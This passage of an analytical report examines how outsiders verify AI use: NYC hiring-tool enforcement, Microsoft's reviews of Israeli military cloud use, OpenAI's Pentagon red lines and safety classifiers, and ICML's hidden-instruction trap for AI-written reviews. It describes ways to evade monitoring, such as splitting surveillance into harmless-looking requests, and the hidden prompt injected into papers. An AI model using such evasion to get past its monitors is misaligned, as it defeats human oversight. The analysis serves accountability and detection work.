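The department has become more assertive under Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. In February the department inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses, according to DCWP (2026). The campaign targeted agencies that exploit job seekers, and its announcement does not seem to have concerned AI tools, but it shows the department can look for violations without waiting for complaints. The department does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026.

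### What city agencies report about themselves

Under a separate law, Local Law 35, the city publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. In August 2026 the Comptroller published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how the city governs AI. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the follow-up found that the city still had no complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and left some risk assessments voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that agencies were not reporting their AI use clearly and that there was still no consensus on what counts as AI.

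The city replied that the list it published in March contained a record number of tools. The increase could come from better reporting or from agencies using more tools, and in either case the number of tools missing from the list is still unknown.

In the 2023 audit, officials at the Department of Buildings said they had no AI policies because the department did not use AI. But the department allowed the inspectors who carry out its facade safety programme to use AI tools to spot defects, and did not require them to report it, according to The Forum, a local newspaper. The officials may have been right about the department's own software, but their answer left out AI that could affect whether a dangerous wall passed inspection.

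The city could estimate how many tools are missing from the agencies' list by comparing it with a second, independent list. Suppose agencies report 90 tools and a search of purchasing records finds 50, of which 30 are among the 90. Agencies have then reported 60% of the tools found in the search. If they reported the same share of all their tools, the total is about 150, and about 60 are missing from their list. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the same tools tend to be missing from both lists, as software bought by private facade inspectors would be.

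A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability could do this sort of work. City law gave the administration until June 2026 to create the office, which is meant to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. By September the city had budgeted six positions for the office but had announced no other plans for it.

### Making silence informative

The most direct remedy would be a law requiring every employer above a certain size to publish a dated statement saying whether it uses hiring software. Anyone could then spot an employer that had published nothing, and the city could punish a false "no". The law would have to prescribe the wording, because some employers in the Cornell sample had volunteered statements that they did not "solely" rely on automated tools, and an employer can meet that description and still be covered by Local Law 144. A statement such as "No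 software scores, ranks or rejects applicants for our New York jobs" would be much easier to check.

This duty would fall on many employers that have nothing to report. If 50,000 of them each spent two hours on the statement, it would take 100,000 hours a year. A personnel manager might also sign it without knowing that the company's recruitment website ranks applicants automatically. A defence contractor can likewise certify in good faith that it does not use Claude and be wrong. Exempting small firms would remove much of the work, but their applicants would remain as unsure as they are now about whether an AI tool is used.

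Two newer state laws require employers to disclose AI use but not non-use. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify employees when they use AI in employment decisions, and Connecticut will require notices that name the tool starting in October 2027. The absence of a notice will therefore be ambiguous in those states as well.

Wright and colleagues would mainly change the law's definition of a covered tool. They suggest including any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. This definition would leave less room for interpretation, but it would bring more tools under the law. Employers would have to pay for audits of software that barely affects their decisions. Wright and colleagues accept that the present definition may give employers an incentive to rely less on software, and the new one would remove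 it. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short disclosure for every scoring tool and a full audit only for those with real influence on decisions.

Vendors' records could reveal employers that disclose nothing. A vendor knows which customers pay for its scoring feature and may know which job postings they used it on. DCWP could compare a list of New York customers with the published audits and question those that had none. But Local Law 144 does not make vendors responsible for audits, and the city has limited power over companies based elsewhere, so the state might have to act. Vendors would object that their customer lists are commercial secrets. The records would also not cover software that employers built themselves or recruiters' use of general-purpose chatbots to assess CVs. They would show that an employer had access to a score, but not how much the score affected its decisions.

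DCWP would need the employer's own documents to find out how much the tool counted. Suppose an employer calls its tool a minor factor, but its records show that it interviewed 100 of 1,000 applicants and that 95 of the people it interviewed were among the 100 highest scorers. Recruiters working independently of the tool would be very unlikely to choose so many of the same applicants.

Sources differ on whether DCWP can already demand such records. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 gives the department no proactive investigatory powers. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, and WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department may therefore already have enough power and not be using it. But a subpoena helps only if the records exist, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders*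 (2023) mentions keeping records of hiring tools only as a compliance tip. Requiring employers to keep these records would take storage and legal time, and employers would hold more of applicants' personal information for longer.

More inspections would also give employers less reason to hide a bad audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, so with a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is about $5,500. A discrimination claim can cost far more. The first federal case over biased hiring software settled for $365,000 in 2023. If inspections raised the chance of being caught to 20%, the expected penalty would rise to about $110,000. The city or state could also try to protect employers from lawsuits based on audits they publish, but that would take evidence away from applicants whom the tool had treated unfairly.

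## Microsoft and OpenAI: checking what a military customer does

New York City could ask software vendors which employers pay them to score job applicants. Cloud and AI companies hold similar records about their military customers. Microsoft used its records to investigate whether Israel's Ministry of Defense was storing the results of mass surveillance on Microsoft's servers. OpenAI says it can verify that the Pentagon does not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons. A provider can see how much of its service a customer uses and sometimes what the customer asks for, but it usually has to infer the purpose.

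### Microsoft's two reviews

In early 2025, employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry and hired an outside firm to help. That May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The Decoder notes that Google and Amazon, but not Microsoft, take part in Nimbus, Israel's government cloud programme.

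On 6 August the Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, stored recordings of millions of calls that Palestinians made each day in a separate area within Azure. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

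Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services, Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

| | First review, May 2025 | Second review, from August 2025 |
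|---|---|---|
| Question | Did anyone use Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza, or did the ministry break Microsoft's terms? | Did a military unit use Azure to store calls obtained through mass surveillance? |
| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails, messages and other business records |
| Stated limits | Customers' own servers and other companies' clouds | The ministry's content, which Microsoft would not open |
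| Result | No evidence of harm or of a breach | Evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report |
| Action | None against the ministry | Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services |

The main difference between Microsoft's two reviews was that in the second, the reviewers had a specific allegation, which named a unit, a service and a type of file. They could look for matching accounts and charges instead of asking employees whether they knew of any harm. Smith wrote that the company does not open customers' content in this type of investigation, so the ministry's files were closed to the second review and presumably to the first.

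The question about harm was also nearly impossible to answer from Microsoft's records, because an officer who uses a recording to choose a target does so outside Azure. But the first review had also cleared the ministry of breaking Microsoft's terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and storage on that scale should have left traces in the company's accounts. "No evidence" probably described accurately what the reviewers had found, but it was weak evidence about what the ministry was doing.

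Storage bills show how much data a customer keeps, but not what the data contains. Suppose a unit recorded a million calls an hour, the figure in the Guardian's headline, and the average call lasted two minutes. Phone-quality audio takes up about 100 kilobytes a minute, so a year of recordings would fill about 1,750 terabytes. That would stand out in one customer's bills, but about 110 security cameras recording around the clock at four megabits per second would fill the same space. Charges for other services could help to distinguish the two, because a customer that also buys a lot of speech transcription and translation is probably storing recorded speech.

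Microsoft has never publicly confirmed that the files were recordings of calls. According to sources cited in Davies and Abraham (2025), *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*, the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, describes giving the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was permitted. This was a sensible way to proceed without opening the files, because only the ministry could explain its data.

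### What the sources knew

Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments. An intelligence officer who has worked with a surveillance system knows its purpose, which an invoice does not record. But such sources choose what to disclose, and they may have a grudge or misunderstand parts of the system they never worked on. Readers cannot question them if they are anonymous, so their accounts are much more credible when other evidence supports them.

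The Guardian's sources said the recordings were stored in the Netherlands, and Microsoft's records showed that the ministry had used storage there. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the unit was storing intercepted calls on Azure. If the sources' account was ten times as likely to appear when this was true as when it was false, it would raise the probability to about 53%. If the storage records were five times as likely when it was true, they would raise the probability further, to about 85%. This calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent, but they were not entirely so, because the Guardian also had leaked Microsoft documents and the reviewers may have been reading the originals.

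Some Microsoft employees may have known more than its headquarters did. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft Israel had left after an internal investigation into the office's work with the ministry. According to The Jerusalem Post, the investigation followed a claim that local management had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on the reported investigation, and its final summary, released in June, does not mention it.

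The summary states that Covington's factual findings did not change after September. It also lists improvements, including stricter review of national security contracts before Microsoft signs them and a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report suspected misuse anonymously. Employees might use it to alert headquarters to a concern before a newspaper reports it. But the channel is for employees, so an Israeli intelligence officer would still need another way to report misuse.

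Microsoft also promised to review how it oversees employees' security clearances outside the United States. An employee with a clearance from the customer's government may know what a project is for but be forbidden to tell the company, even through an anonymous form.

Outsiders continue to bring evidence of this kind. In December 2026, two advocacy groups cited a whistleblower's evidence in a Dutch privacy complaint against Microsoft, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The groups say the evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch facility to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

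### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's August article, when Microsoft had barely started its review. Intelligence sources told Davies and Abraham that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the reporters' questions. Microsoft still had its own records of the storage it had supplied, so its reviewers could find evidence even after the recordings were gone.

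Microsoft's action may have done little to stop the surveillance. In May 2026 the news agency JNS cited a report that some of Israel's defence cloud infrastructure had moved to Amazon and Google. Microsoft can now more plausibly claim that its own cloud does not hold the recordings, but it has also lost any ability it had to monitor them. The ministry kept access to Microsoft's other services. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups urged the company to suspend any other business that contributes to abuses by the Israeli military. To do that, Microsoft would also have to find out what the ministry used those services for.

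### OpenAI's three red lines

OpenAI wants to detect misuse while it is happening. In February 2026, it agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. At the time, the government was blacklisting Anthropic for insisting on similar limits.

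OpenAI describes several safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices, which are computers in the field such as the one on board a drone. OpenAI controls what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that these are small models that monitor a large one and can potentially block it from taking certain actions. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

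The published contract language prohibits less than OpenAI's red lines do. It permits "all lawful purposes" and prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If no rule required human control in some situation, the Pentagon could cross OpenAI's red line without breaking that clause. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. This would not close a gap that already existed at signing.

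On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced an addition to the contract that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for surveillance of Americans at home. A second sentence prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services. OpenAI says on its website that serving those agencies would require a new agreement. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would take only "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

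### What a provider can see

A company that runs a model can normally record each request, the documents attached to it, the answer, the time and the account. This is far more than Microsoft could learn from its storage bills. OpenAI has not published how much of this information its staff can see on a classified network or how long anyone keeps it.

Even a full record can leave the purpose unclear. Suppose an analyst uploads the movements of 500 phones and asks the model where each one spends the night. OpenAI could see that this is location tracking but might not be able to tell whether the phones belong to Americans, whether a court approved the collection, or whether the analyst is looking for foreign spies or for people who attended a protest. The analyst could also remove the place names and ask the model to group 500 sets of coordinates, as a delivery company might.

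The low rate of misuse also means that most of a classifier's alarms could be false. Suppose the military sends ten million requests a month, of which 1,000 involve forbidden surveillance, and a classifier catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the rest. It would raise 800 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Ten cleared reviewers who each checked 50 alarms a working day could just about keep up, but they would need enough context to recognize the 7% that were real.

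A user could also split a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces. They might ask the model to tidy a list of addresses in one request, match names across two files in another, and summarize someone's public posts in a third. A classifier that examines each request separately would probably pass them all. One that examines an account's whole history is more likely to catch the project, particularly if it is mass surveillance, because processing records on a million people takes many requests or very large files. A dossier on one journalist would be much harder to spot, though it might not count as "mass" surveillance.

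The provider knows least about what happens to an answer after it leaves the system. An officer can copy a summary into a targeting program that OpenAI does not run. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he replied that he did not know. OpenAI may see more than Anthropic did because it runs its own monitoring, but the military would still hold the records linking an answer to a strike.

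"Independently" also overstates OpenAI's independence, because although OpenAI does not have to rely on the Pentagon's word, it has a financial interest in what it finds. Its 2025 prototype deal with the Pentagon, which the classified work extends, is worth up to $200 million. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would then lose the business and might face retaliation like that against Anthropic. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has criticized the growing role of technology companies in overseeing military products in which they have a financial stake.

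### What "intentionally" changes

Because the surveillance clause includes the word "intentionally", a verifier has to establish what the user meant to do, as well as look for Americans' data in the requests. If OpenAI found that an analyst had processed thousands of Americans' messages, the Pentagon could answer that it was investigating foreigners and that the Americans' messages were collected along with theirs. Intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, and the government considers it legal.

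A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the wording a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). The article cites the 2013 Senate testimony of James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that it routinely did.

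There is a reasonable case for some such qualification, because foreigners under legitimate surveillance talk to Americans, and a flat ban would put the Pentagon in breach whenever one of those conversations appeared in a file. But the contract could have allowed for this without referring to intent. For example, it could have required the user to record a legal basis before submitting data on more than 100 Americans, and OpenAI could then have looked for large files with no such record. The Pentagon might have found this burdensome, and OpenAI would still have needed some way to recognize Americans in the data.

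Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count building dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". He also did not believe that the contract contained the exclusion of the NSA. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his doubt about definitions does not depend on trusting him, because the published clauses do not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring".

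In a statement carried by techyes, OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters responded to such criticism by saying that the agreement does not allow anyone to collect or analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Her statement is clearer than the contract language, but it is the company's interpretation of that language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, suggested that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently, and said that only publishing it would settle the matter. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, told one critic that the company was not obliged to share the wording.

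Mulligan also told a questioner that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale, but a declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. OpenAI's amendment does cover purchased data. Still, a provider that misunderstands what its customer already does may build classifiers that detect the wrong thing.

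### Does staying in the cloud keep a model out of weapons?

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on an edge device, and that its contract permits only cloud deployment. This is a good argument about a drone that must keep flying and choosing targets after the enemy jams its radio, because a model in a distant data centre could not control it.

The argument is weaker for weapons that stay connected. A model in the cloud could examine images from a drone, pick a target and send the coordinates back, if the link was fast and reliable enough. It could also compile a target list before launch, and software on the weapon could do the rest. In neither case would OpenAI's model leave the data centre. The military could also use the model to write code for a weapon, or use its answers to train a smaller model that fits on a drone.

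The cloud-only rule is therefore best understood as a limit on where the model runs, which OpenAI should be able to verify fairly well if its security holds and nobody copies the model. To verify that the model plays no part in autonomous weapons, OpenAI would need to know which other systems receive its answers and whether a person reviews them first. OpenAI might be able to see a permanent automated connection to a targeting program in the account's settings or the pattern of requests, but it would find it much harder to detect an officer who approves every suggestion within two seconds.

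### Evidence since February

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit and reported on them in September 2026. They include a version of OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, under which company engineers work alongside the military and can be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. This supports OpenAI's claim that its staff are involved, but the engineers' stated job is to help the government use the system. The contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain how OpenAI checks compliance, but the government blacked out the whole section.

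None of the papers released on Google's or xAI's deals contains an oversight section. This does not rule out oversight at those companies, because The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on their classified work.

In another document in the release, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not include it (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's explanation may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the signed contract. The request does show that the Pentagon wanted to weaken one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on.

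The exclusion of intelligence agencies also has an unclear boundary. OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the amendment, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement. But the same officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and a verifier would want to know whether people who work for both could use the same account.

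OpenAI also supplies the military outside the classified agreement. In February it announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with 3 million users (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). The Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only at the end of August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Analysing purchased data about Americans might not require a classified network, so a check on the classified deployment alone could miss it.

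OpenAI repeated in September that its signed agreement prohibits all three uses. It does not appear to have published how many requests its classifiers have flagged, how many of those its staff investigated, or whether the staff found a violation. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate how likely its monitoring is to catch a violation.

### How much should a provider look?

Microsoft's refusal to open the ministry's files upheld a principle that most of its customers depend on, that the company does not read what they store. A hospital or a newspaper could hardly use a cloud whose owner read its files whenever someone made an accusation. But the same principle meant that Microsoft needed a newspaper to tell it what the ministry might be doing. If the Guardian's account is right about the scale, the ministry was one of Microsoft's largest storage users.

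If a customer encrypts its stored files and keeps the key, the storage provider cannot read them. But a model normally has to process requests in readable form, so the company that runs it can check them without breaking encryption. OpenAI can therefore offer monitoring that a storage company sometimes can't, although its customers must let its software read everything they submit.

Some checks would reveal less of the customer's data. A cloud provider's contracts with militaries could entitle it to an explanation if storage or transcription rose suddenly. If the explanation was unconvincing, the two sides could agree on a program that scans the files and reports only how many hours of recorded speech they contain, much as chemical inspectors can limit a laboratory test to banned substances. The customer would have to supply the key if it had encrypted the files, and the number of hours would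 not show who was speaking or why.

For OpenAI's classified work, an auditor with a security clearance and no stake in the contract could read a random sample of requests. If none of 3,000 requests included bulk data on Americans, the auditor could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate was below about one in 1,000. At ten million requests a month, that could still mean up to about 10,000 such requests. The auditor would do better to concentrate on large uploads and on accounts that the classifiers had flagged, and to test the classifiers with invented surveillance requests to see how many they miss.

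Customers can avoid the provider's monitoring by running the software themselves. Stanciuc reported in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (October 2026) that Microsoft was making AI tools available on customers' own hardware and letting European partners oversee its engineers' access. Many customers have good reasons to want this protection from their provider, but an army that runs a model on its own servers also avoids the provider's classifiers. Monitoring by the provider is therefore most useful for models that a customer cannot get any other way, and a military with a good enough open-weight model has little reason to accept it.

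## Peer reviewers and newspapers: detecting AI use from the text

Microsoft and OpenAI have records of what their customers do, but an editor checking whether a reviewer used a language model usually has only the review. In 2026 the organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made AI use easier to detect by arranging in advance for AI-written reviews to contain particular phrases. Most other checks, including a large study of American newspapers, use software that classifies finished text by its style.

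### Two policies and a hidden instruction

ICML reviewers disagree about using AI to review papers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes a small survey of past reviewers. About 40% strongly preferred a ban on language models, and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some use.

ICML therefore adopted two policies. Policy A banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The organizers did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B, so every Policy A reviewer had agreed to work without a language model.

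*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains how the organizers then tested that promise. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the paper's file, they put an instruction that a human reader would not normally see, telling any language model to include both phrases in the review. Whenever the phrases turned up in a Policy A review, someone checked that the reviewer was not just reporting the hidden text.

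The list has 170,000 × 169,999 / 2, or about 14.4 billion, possible pairs of phrases. A reviewer who writes without AI may still use some of the phrases by chance. If a review contains six of them, it contains 15 pairs, so the chance that one of these is the pair drawn for that paper is 15 in 14.4 billion, or about one in a billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, roughly the number ICML received, the chance of even one false match would be about 0.00008. The organizers' figure for the Policy A reviews is 0.0001.

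The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. This was about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, so the share was higher among reviews by people who had promised not to use AI. ICML deleted the flagged reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Each submission has to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the flagged reviewers had been named this way. ICML rejected the 497 papers that had named them, about 2% of all submissions.

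### Why false matches are so unlikely

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) developed the method that ICML adapted. Looking for words that language models overuse would be simpler, but a person who naturally writes that way would come under suspicion every time, and people's habits change as they read more AI-written text. A randomly drawn marker avoids both problems because a reviewer's style cannot depend on a draw the reviewer doesn't know about.

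Testing thousands of reviews at once creates another difficulty. Suppose the organizers have 110,000 possible markers, draw one for each of 10,000 reviews, and will accept a 1% chance of making any false accusation. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides that 1% equally among the reviews, allowing each a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a false match. But a review that contains even one candidate marker by coincidence has a 1 in 110,000 chance of a false match, which is above that limit, so the organizers could never flag anyone.

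Rao and colleagues instead apply the organizers' 1% limit to all the reviews together. They count every appearance of any candidate marker in any review, before looking up which marker belongs to which paper. If there are at most 1,100 appearances, the chance of any false match is at most 1,100 in 110,000, or 1%, and they can flag every review that contains its own paper's marker. If there are more, they set aside the reviews or markers with the most appearances until at most 1,100 appearances remain. This may let some AI-written reviews through, but it keeps the chance of any false match within the 1% limit.

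The method produced no false positives in tests on more than 10,000 reviews. One of its designers, Nihar Shah, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair, so he has a stake in its reputation. Still, an outsider can check the arithmetic behind the guarantee. The guarantee covers only coincidences, so a clerical mix-up between two papers could still lead to a false accusation.

### Why 795 is a minimum

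In ICML's trials, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the real rate was 80%, the 795 flagged reviews would imply about 1,000 reviews in which the reviewer gave the paper to a model and copied its answer. The 80% rate doesn't apply to reviewers who broke Policy A in other ways.

A reviewer who writes a draft and asks a model to improve the English also breaks Policy A, but the check can miss this because the model may never receive the paper containing the instruction. Such use is probably common. In ICML's surveys, about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model for polishing, although many of them would presumably have chosen Policy B. The organizers also say the check is easy to avoid. The true number of violations could therefore be several times 795.

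The check works best for a complete ban. Under Policy B, a reviewer may give the paper to a model for a permitted purpose, so finding the phrases in the review would not prove a violation. ICML acted only on Policy A reviews, even though Policy B also forbids having a model write the review. Agarwal and colleagues had already acknowledged that parts of Policy B could not realistically be enforced.

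### Consent and proportionality

Policy A reviewers had accepted the ban, and ICML had warned them that it could reject their own papers if they violated it. ICML had also announced that it would use automated tools to detect AI use, but the announcement did not mention hidden instructions.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026, and some of its reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the computer scientist Sören Auer wrote that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that peer review depends on. Auer had noticed the hidden text in a paper, assumed its authors had put it there to cheat, and initially rejected the paper. The organizers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalize authors, but reviewers who didn't ask might have penalized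 them. Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for ICML's check.

The objection about consent is weaker in ICML's case, because its reviewers could choose the policy that allowed AI. The penalty is harder to defend. Rejecting a reviewer's paper also punishes co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague wrote the review. ICML applied the penalty without judging the quality of the review or how much of it the model had written. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the conference to give violators' names to other conferences and journals that ask. On the other hand, some authors had required human reviewers and did not get them. Barring only the reviewer from the next conference would have spared the co-authors, though it might have deterred fewer people.

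### AI-written text in newspapers

Newspaper articles contain no planted phrases, so a verifier has to judge them by their style. A detector is a program trained on large collections of human-written and AI-written text to tell the two apart. Testers have to measure its false-alarm rate, usually on texts published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because the rate can't be calculated in advance as ICML's was.

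*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in total. The combined share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

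To measure false alarms, the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flags in the main sample would be false. False alarms therefore should not change the 9% estimate much, provided Pangram errs no more often on local news than on national opinion pieces. It is less clear what the flagged articles have in common, because the label "mixed" could cover anything from a rewritten paragraph to a mostly generated story.

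Three of the study's authors work for Pangram, but the researchers compared Pangram's detector with a competitor, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, and the two agreed on 88%. They also cite an independent audit by two University of Chicago economists. BFI's summary of that audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports error rates close to zero for Pangram, whereas open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text.

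Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. Two had a public ban, so a flagged article in either of those papers could count against a claim of non-use.

One flag would still be weak evidence that a newspaper had broken its own ban on AI. Suppose a newspaper group bans AI and publishes 100,000 articles a year, 100 of which staff secretly wrote with AI. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 90 correct flags and about 100 false ones. More than half of the flagged articles would have been written without AI, because so few of the group's articles were AI-written.

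### Newer tests of detectors

Detector companies advertise near-perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites Pangram's claim of 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text. Four tests from 2026 support the low false-alarm rates but also show that the share of AI text a detector misses depends heavily on how people use AI.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had models write new peer reviews and polish old human ones. The research group Epoch AI compared text from simple prompts with text in which a model imitated a particular author. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite abstracts of scientific papers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated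 web content* (2026) tested Pangram on old web pages and on machine-written text in languages other than English. Pangram's results were as follows:

| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | None | 1.7% of fully generated reviews |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | None from simple prompts, 10% of imitations |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
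| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 2 of 20,100 | About 29% of non-English texts |

The tests covered different versions of Pangram and did not all count "mixed" labels the same way, so small differences between the rows mean little. The range in Nakajima and Mizuno's test is too large to explain that way. Pangram missed 26 of 400 rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 but 319 of 400 by Muse-Glimmer, a newer open-weight model from Meta. It also missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

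New models are a problem for other detectors too. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on Meta's earlier models and set them to flag 1% of human abstracts. These detectors caught more than 99% of rewrites by the last model before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Running 23 detectors, one for each model, caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged about 12% of human abstracts. Pangram had retired the version Nakajima and Mizuno tested by the end of September 2026, so their figures for Pangram may be out of date.

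AI-polished reviews cause both false accusations and missed violations. When Saha and colleagues had models polish human-written reviews, Pangram labelled about 3% of them AI-generated and about 75% human-written. A conference relying on these labels would accuse some reviewers who had followed the rules if it allowed polishing, and would miss most reviewers who had used AI only to polish if it banned all AI use. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate could mean 75 wrongful accusations.

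Their results also cast doubt on a widely reported estimate by Pangram's maker that AI had written 21% of the reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026. When a model expanded a human reviewer's main points into a full review, Pangram labelled more than 90% of the results AI-generated, so some of the 21% could be reviews whose judgements came from a person.

### Refuting a claim and confirming one

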